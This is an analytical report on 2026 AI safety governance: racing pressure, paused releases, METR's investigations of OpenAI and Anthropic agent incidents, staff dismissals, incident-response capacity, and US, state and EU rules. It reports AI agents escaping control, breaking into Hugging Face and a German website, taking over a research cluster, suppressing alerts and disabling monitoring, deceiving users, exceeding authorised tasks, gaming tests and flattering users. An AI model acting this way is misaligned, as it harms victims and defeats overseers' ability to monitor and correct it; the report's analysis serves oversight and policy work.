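Employees have provided evidence linking competition to technical failures. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises an Axios investigation from November 2026, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff accused managers of prioritising winning the race over safety. They worried most about unreleased models, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave well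 only during the test. Some researchers were confident that people could stay in control, while others wanted to pause the training of new models.

The AI researchers' accounts are less specific than those of Uber's employees, who described an order tied to a particular demonstration after the Tempe crash. The researchers described a disagreement about priorities, and a manager could sincerely believe that the safety work was sufficient. An account of a company cutting short a named test to meet a launch date would be much stronger evidence.

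The incentive to hurry is easier to document than its effects. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions, which they would have to justify with steadily better models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to employees at AI companies, told Mills that the companies are in a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about whether to stop.

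### When companies did slow down

Competition does not always stop companies from giving up time for safety. OpenAI has done so several times. It paused some training after the Hugging Face incident. In late September it disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training for the second time in three months. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

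OpenAI then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

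These decisions followed bad news about safety, so by Barkett and colleagues' test they look like learning. No team in the 43 simulation games ever delayed a system over safety, but these decisions show that real companies, which have more to lose than players do, don't always behave the same way.

However, OpenAI's agents had taken control of one of its own research clusters, and a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so in both cases the company would have borne much of the harm itself. None of these delays tested the harder case in the race models, where a developer cannot avoid a shared catastrophe by holding back.

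The delay to the product was also fairly short. In *AI #195* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after OpenAI was reported to have shelved its predecessor. That might have been enough time to correct the faults, and a short delay does not by itself show haste.

Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have waited if it had no competitors. It might have tested for months longer, but it might also have had less reason to protect its reputation, since customers could not have gone elsewhere. It would be more practical for researchers to compare one company's releases over several years and see whether it spent less time testing when a rival was about to launch something similar. They would need the start and end dates of each round of tests, along with any changes in what the tests covered.

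### Appeals for a common slowdown

Many people in the industry believe that no company can slow down much on its own. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of the company's other co-founders signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

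Notebookcheck explains that the letter's signatories want a mechanism in place before AI can automate AI research, because the speed of human work would no longer limit progress after that point. The letter does not ask anyone to stop now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies after its publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had also helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

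In September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down so that researchers could develop effective safeguards. President Trump called such appeals a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China. Both companies kept building more powerful systems.

The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from stepping back alone. More than a thousand people signed, and they are well placed to know. But the statement also suits a company that would rather not slow down alone, and signing it requires very little. Support for common rules could therefore reflect sincere concern, self-interest or both.

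Amodei later said, after Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company would not speed up training and deployment until it was confident enough in their safety, and that it would not yield to business or political pressure, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. His assurance sounds firmer than the February policy, in which Anthropic declined to make its strictest measures unconditional. But it is not binding, whereas changes to the policy need the board's approval.

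### Why a joint slowdown is hard

A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same. Fortune (2026) describes the need for a system that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some experts compare such a system to nuclear arms control. American companies and officials also fear that China would use a slowdown to take the lead. Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and modify, so no single company or government can control them.

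It is also unclear what an inspector would check. Cotra, who works for the evaluation group METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that talk of verification is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An inspector could confirm, for instance, that a company had used less computing power without learning whether its models had become safer.

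In the United States, the companies also face a legal obstacle, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. A developer may slow down on its own, but a shared promise to train fewer or weaker models could look like a cartel restricting supply. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

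The plaintiffs would have to show an agreement, since executives can hold the same opinion without conspiring. But even a weak case may discourage the detailed talks that a slowdown would require. Companies would have to discuss which training runs to limit, by how much and for how long, and a record of those talks would look far more like an agreement than a public essay does.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to clarify which exchanges are legally safe, such as companies warning each other about a dangerous fault. Guidance would be less useful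 for an agreement to limit development, which comes much closer to what the law forbids.

A government could avoid much of this problem by ordering every developer to slow down, because the companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. The Trump administration has shown it can hold back individual models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. But the administration has acted with few published rules, so companies cannot predict restrictions and plan for them, and they cannot assume that their rivals will face the same ones.

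### The terms for outside investigators

The terms on which outsiders investigate a failure partly determine whether the public learns the facts. OpenAI and Anthropic both invited METR to investigate their incidents, but on very different terms. For the OpenAI investigation, METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research.

| | OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident | Anthropic's four incidents |
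|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | May extend beyond the period of the incidents |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Wide-ranging access to transcripts |
| Staff | Answered the investigators' questions | May share confidential information |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Terms not in Anthropic's announcement |
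| Result | Report published on 26 August | No findings known by early December |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their OpenAI investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI defined the period covered as starting on 26 June, rather than the 7 July reported by Fortune (2026), but nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigation addressed seven questions and excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents during training. The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

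According to The Decoder, METR says that in a full investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. That could take weeks or months. By this standard, the OpenAI inquiry could establish what the agents had done but not why OpenAI's training had produced such agents.

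However, OpenAI gave the investigators more than it had first offered. The original plan was for two days on site, but when Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a more complete set of transcripts. The investigators took no payment, though they accepted computing credits worth about $400,000 for their experiments. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

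Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs a company's invitation has a reason to be gentle. The NTSB had no such reason when it investigated Uber, because it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

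Anthropic's terms come closer to METR's standard. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. They had signed the agreement by early September, so the first eight weeks would have ended around early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, but an extension or the size of the task could explain this. Anthropic had OpenAI's example to learn from and more time to prepare, so the difference in terms does not prove that it is more open by nature.

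### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR's other work at Anthropic shows that an outside reviewer can see much more than the public does. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Anthropic was willing to let this unfavourable review appear.

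Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it removed nothing.

In October Anthropic went much further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety. The team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said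 it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

In this case, competition kept the evidence from the public, not distrust of the investigators. The secrecy may even have a safety benefit, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could accelerate the race. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement because they can't check its reasoning. METR did secure the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

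The August report shows how a public version can omit uncertainty expressed in the private one. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

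Such a small gap matters when a company attaches consequences to a threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public wording gave outsiders less reason to ask whether they had, though it was not false.

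### Dismissals and resignations

Employees can also disclose information from inside a company, and in October a dispute arose over how they may do so. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts.

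OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It did not say publicly what the three had shared.

Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals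 had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts may be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a system safer. Outsiders cannot judge the company's motive without knowing what the three shared, and OpenAI has a reason not to publish material it considers sensitive.

The effect on colleagues may be the same whatever the motive. An employee who cannot tell which conversation with METR went too far has good reason to say less in the next one. Clear permission in advance would make staff less afraid to talk, and Anthropic's agreement with METR provides it by letting them share confidential information. Anthropic's February policy also allows anonymous reports of violations, promises to protect people who make them from retaliation, and rules out contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These protections will not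 be properly tested until someone makes a report that the company dislikes.

Other staff left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too. According to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

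Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because the job involved turning internal findings into public statements. But the word "broken" does not identify a finding that OpenAI ignored or left out. People who resign in protest are likely to be the most worried, so their views are weak evidence of how common such worries are. Resigning can free someone to speak in general terms, but it also removes a person who could have objected at the next release meeting.

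### How distrust can feed on itself

These events suggest a loop in which distrust makes people share less, faults last longer as a result, and outsiders who discover the faults trust the company even less. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

Some evidence supports the idea that distrust reduces disclosure. The OpenAI dismissals followed a quarrel over what staff could tell outsiders, and Wijk and colleagues chose their words carefully, partly because they feared that companies would stop inviting investigators. Commercial secrecy also reduces disclosure, as Anthropic's redactions show, because even a company that trusted METR completely would want to hide its methods from competitors.

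It is harder to show that a lack of disclosure lets faults persist. OpenAI's staff failed to pass on warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, but nothing suggests that they distrusted each other. The best evidence comes from a case in which disclosure helped, since Anthropic might have taken even longer to find its fourth incident if it had not been gathering transcripts for METR. One case cannot show how many other faults remain hidden, and Anthropic's wider search found no others as serious.

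Discovering faults damaged trust. After the July incidents, Chan said that outsiders "can't trust them completely" and used the incidents to question the safety tests that companies publish. Late disclosure can make even a minor fault, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, look like a cover-up, even if the company has only just found out about it.

The loop might also run between companies or countries. If a developer expects rivals to exploit or publicise its failures, it has a reason not to warn them about a fault that their own models may share. But some warnings did reach rivals in 2026, when OpenAI's openness about an embarrassing failure led Anthropic to search for failures of its own.

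### When distrust helps

Some distrust is useful, because people who trust a company too much check its work less, as the FAA did with Boeing. Doubts about AI companies have had some good results. After the incidents, Anthropic gave METR far more access than before, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers have since corrected or qualified the company's public statements.

Distrust does the most good when it leads to an inspection, but it can also lead people to hide things, which does the most harm. The outcome depends partly on whether someone can receive confidential information without passing it to competitors or punishing the person who reported it. Cotra wants companies to go further and publish the evidence behind their claims, so that researchers can develop safety standards without relying on anyone's private judgement. The November redactions show how much competition hinders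 this. A rule requiring every developer to publish the same evidence would at least mean that the most open company was not the only one giving away its secrets.

Outside checks do little to restore trust if people distrust the checkers too. Mills reports that independent safety groups face a "trust gap" because some have close ties to the industry and because AI companies and researchers share many of the same funders. METR refuses payment, which addresses part of this concern, but it still depends on the companies for access. A reviewer that could demand records by law would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

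## Whether institutions can respond in time

Even a reviewer with full access prevents harm only if somebody acts on the findings soon enough. Responding involves six kinds of work, and a single organisation is rarely responsible for all of them.

| Stage | The task | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that a system is misbehaving | Developers' monitoring teams, victims, cloud providers, users |
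| Escalation | Tell someone with the authority to act | On-call staff and managers; companies that report to governments |
| Investigation | Find out what happened and why | Developers, outside evaluators, state and federal officials |
| Containment | Stop the harm from spreading | Whoever runs the affected computers |
| Repair | Correct the model, its training or the network | Developers, and victims for their own systems |
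| Rule-making | Change what everyone has to do | Company boards, agencies, legislatures, courts |

Handovers between organisations can fail as easily as those inside a company. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it cancelled the affected credentials, tightened the controls on its servers, brought in forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It is less clear what OpenAI told the government. When The National (2026) asked two days after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, the FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House's cyber office had answered by publication.

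### Why small changes can overwhelm a team

A simple queue shows how social and technical failures can together overload a team that could cope with either. The numbers are invented. Suppose an investigating body can close 10 cases a month and receives 8. The average time from a case's arrival to its closure, in months, is

T = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

which here is 1/(10 − 8), or half a month.

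To derive the formula, suppose an average of L cases are already open when a new one arrives. The team needs 1/capacity of a month for each case, so the new one stays open for an average of T = (L + 1)/capacity months. L also equals arrivals × T, because cases arrive at that rate and each stays open for T months on average. Substituting this into the first equation gives the formula. In the example, four cases are open on average, and a new case waits an average of twelve days before the team spends three days on it.

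| Situation | Arrivals a month | Capacity a month | Average time to close | Average open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 10 | Half a month | 4 |
| More failures | 9 | 10 | 1 month | 9 |
| Distrust slows access to records | 8 | 9 | 1 month | 8 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | No stable average | Grows without limit |

Either change alone doubles the delay. With both, the number of open cases would keep rising, even though the team can close exactly as many cases as it receives on average. This is because the team runs out of work in quiet months and cannot save the spare time for busy ones. If it started with no open cases, it would have about 11 on average after one year and 23 after four.

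The formula assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently, that the time each one needs varies widely, and that a single team takes them in order and never drops any. If every case needed the same amount of work, the average at the starting point would be 0.3 months instead of 0.5. Clustered arrivals would make the delays longer, and the incidents of July 2026 came to light in a cluster, partly because one company's disclosure led others to search their records.

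Real teams also deal with urgent cases first. Suppose one case a month is serious, and the team always starts it as soon as it finishes its current case. At the starting point, serious cases would then take about six days instead of fifteen. With both changes, they would still take only about seven days, though the backlog of ordinary cases would keep growing. Setting priorities therefore helps a lot, but somebody has to recognise a serious case when it arrives, and the OpenAI staff who handled the June alert did not recognise that it was serious.

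### How many cases arrive

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report on the field, lists 362 recorded AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It is hard to say how much of this 55 percent rise reflects more failures, because public incident databases depend largely on news reports. The counts would have been the same if 1,165 incidents had happened in each year and the share recorded had grown from 20 to 31 percent.

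The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose record is shaped by news reporting. One entry, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a label based on what a news article mentioned. The entry is about OpenAI's response to an incident, a decision to pause work. The monitor can have several such entries for one much-reported event, and it misses events that no journalist hears about.

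Some incidents become public months after they happen. In May 2026, OpenAI agents broke into a German website and used it as a message board, but the public did not learn of this until September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps".

Wider use of AI would raise the number of recorded incidents even if the systems became no less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. A database may also give one entry each to a false police tip and an attack by hundreds of AI agents, although the attack takes far more work to investigate. To estimate the load on investigators, researchers would need to know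 how many hours each case took.

### What investigators need

Those hours depend heavily on access to information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public databases leave out much of what an investigator needs, because companies contribute voluntarily and the most useful material is often sensitive. They sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups:

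- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

Suppose an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger. A malicious web page may have contained the instruction to do so, and the developer may have failed to filter out such instructions. To tell how much each contributed, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, including its written reasoning, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Access to the system itself also helps, as it did when Anthropic reran its models from partway through their attacks and changed its explanation of the attacks.

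Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request. A company that deletes its logs after a few weeks can make a slow investigation impossible.

Investigators can be slow to find a cause even with full access to the records. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. The company had every record, but the cause was not obvious. It eventually suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause harm. Distrust is therefore only one of the things that can slow an investigation, and the drop from 10 cases to 9 in the queue is a guess at the effect of distrust.

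### Noticing failures outside the laboratory

Institutions cannot respond to a failure until somebody notices it. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in AI security, intelligence and related fields about how outsiders might detect a loss of control. They found a large gap between testing models before release and monitoring them in use. In their example, a coding agent given a routine bug to fix at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage.

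The specialists thought an agent's output gave the best behavioural clues. An agent might do far more than its task requires, or apply very sophisticated methods to a trivial goal. Network traffic is another clue. The most capable models usually run in the data centres of a few cloud companies, and an escaped agent that depends on such a model has to keep contacting it. But the companies that can see this traffic are mostly not the ones watching for AI risks. Billing records and purchases of computing power could add evidence, but no institution combines all these sources.

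Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI developers, that would start with public information. They say their main methods don't require privileged access, but they rate the feasibility of spotting an agent's unexpected connections or copies as low unless a regulator can demand data. They also concede that open sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Such a body would be more useful for finding patterns over months than for stopping an attack in progress.

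Pilditch warned that people tend to check a useful agent's work less and less. A monitor that watches only the agent would also miss this change.

### The evidence dilemma and the pace of rules

Rule-making is the slowest stage. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but most risk management remained voluntary.

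The July incidents supplied some of the missing evidence, so the months that followed are a fair test of how fast governments can act on it. The United States had already begun to act in May, when the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A presidential order in June called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that had been testing models.

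Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework by its August deadline but would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Meeting the deadline shows that the government can work quickly, but outsiders could not judge the result.

In September, six companies signed a White House accord with four commitments and no dates. Officials set deadlines on 3 December, when they met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls are meant partly to ensure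 that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", behaviour that closely matches the July incidents.

The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every December deadline without having been audited.

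The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations had asked for more. They told Senate leaders in a letter on 16 September that audits must be both mandatory and independent. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

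### Bills that start late

Members of Congress proposed laws quickly but did not pass them. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

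*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What developers would face |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
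| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government standards, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on the pace of development |

Unlike the other measures, the SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of development would act on the rate at which new problems arise. Auditors and evaluators add capacity to deal with problems, but at first they may also add cases by finding faults nobody had noticed. Slower development could leave a team of any size with fewer new kinds of failure to handle.

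The bill's weakness is its timing. The government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months, which would have meant June 2028 if Congress had passed the bill on 4 December. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. At that pace, it would release about seven more flagship models during the 18-month delay. An emergency order could cover part of the gap, but officials would need evaluators to tell them when to issue one.

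A new law also needs people to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), assessing a proposal for mandatory checks before release, warns that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, and that the office would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every major release. Because there are only about five leading developers, the think tank adds, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

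A draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies may spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, which is about $14,000 each year for every dollar in the draft. The ratio suggests that a public office may find it hard to outbid the companies for experts, but it does not measure how short of staff CAISI would be, because most of the companies' money would buy chips and buildings.

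The European Union has gone further in law. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission from August 2026 to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and restrict or withdraw them from the market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers shorten an investigation only if officials know what to ask for. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies to analyse the root causes of serious incidents, but the EU had not yet described how to do so.

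### The states move first

American states acted on the Hugging Face incident before Congress did. They used existing laws, which let their attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, demand records and go to court.

| Step | Date | Days after OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records | 4 August 2026 | 14 |
| News of Alabama's subpoena | 24 August 2026 | 34 |
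| News of Delaware's subpoena | 2 November 2026 | 104 |
| California sues | 16 November 2026 | 118 |
| Accord deadline for safety teams and auditors | 31 December 2026 | 163 |
| Accord deadline for minimum standards | 31 January 2027 | 194 |

The first step may be the most useful to investigators because it protects the kind of evidence that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that this step covered even the notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls.

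Alabama's subpoena followed within three weeks (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). The state is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware has a particular connection to OpenAI because it approved the company's conversion to a for-profit structure a year before issuing its own subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

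California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went furthest by suing OpenAI. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

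An official with a subpoena can demand information from a company without being invited in, which METR cannot do. But consumer protection and nuisance laws were not written for escaped AI agents, and a court may take years to decide whether they apply. If several states investigate the same events, they may also duplicate each other's work and take up the time of the engineers who are repairing the system. A company that expects to be sued also has a reason to put less in writing.

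### Faster rules inside companies

Companies changed their own procedures much faster. After the July break-in, OpenAI rewrote its rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitoring software is designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert or pause the activity, so a pause should begin within about an hour of detection.

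Responding an hour sooner would have made a real difference in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Agents first ran their own code on the company's servers on 11 July, and by the next day they had taken production credentials from servers in four regions. The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its procedures so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

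Because OpenAI's rule pauses the agents while a case waits, a delay mostly means lost research time for the company. If the agents kept working while staff investigated, every hour of waiting could add to the damage. The rule also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on the evening before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to stop.

OpenAI's response to the incident is the best evidence that institutions can adapt in time. Despite intense competition, the company announced the rule within about a month and also paused some training for two weeks. But outsiders do not yet know how often staff have followed the rule, or how many alerts they dismiss. Frequent false alarms would pressure staff to dismiss alerts quickly. Reviewers at Anthropic rejected some correct warnings about training tasks.

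The rule also depends on the alert arriving. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint says OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent does that, the 30-minute period never starts. OpenAI's long-term aim is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the delay from human judgement but depend even more on the monitoring software.

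### Systems that nobody can simply pause

A developer can stop a test with little effect on anyone else, but a power company or hospital that relies on an AI system may be unable to shut it down without harming others. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy, water, transport and health care. They treat response capacity as one of five aspects of risk, and argue that weakness there makes the other four worse. Common weaknesses include too few trained staff, immature tools, fragmented procedures, and regulations that do not fit the technology.

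In one invented case, a power grid company uses an AI assistant from an outside supplier. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching operation. A tired operator under time pressure accepts the advice. Other software then reuses the same false information, which strains neighbouring systems. Staff lose more time working out whether the grid company or the supplier is responsible. The attack is technical, but the size of the outage depends largely on staffing, contracts and practice.

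Much AI security research assumes conditions that infrastructure operators do not have. Researchers often test a model offline and can see how it works. Operators have to keep their services running, use suppliers' models they cannot inspect, connect them to old equipment and test them in short periods. Thapa and colleagues therefore want operators to judge a system partly by how quickly they can contain a fault after detecting it. They also recommend limiting what an AI system can control, requiring human approval for important actions and keeping a way to return to an earlier state.

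The review organises existing knowledge and does not measure how long operators take to respond, but it shows why OpenAI's rule may not work for its customers. A grid company can pause its AI system within 30 minutes only if it has kept the staff and equipment to run the grid without it.

### How much response would be enough

The capacity a society needs to respond depends on how much control it has lost. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three levels of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts.

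The mildest level is deviation, in which a system does something its operators did not want, but the harm is limited and people can stop it. The known incidents of 2026 belong to this level. A developer can handle most such cases with good monitoring, clear authority to stop a run and a quick way to warn victims. OpenAI's new rule is meant for these cases.

In a bounded loss of control, the harm is severe and people can contain it only with great difficulty. If agents had copied themselves to many companies' computers in several countries, for example, no single developer could contain the problem. Cloud companies would have to find and cut off the agents, infrastructure operators would have to manage without the affected systems, and governments would have to share information with rivals they distrust. Officials would also need to work out quickly whether they faced a malfunction or an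 attack, which participants in one of RAND's exercises could not agree on. Emergency powers like those in the SAFE AI Act would help, but an order to one American company would not stop copies running abroad.

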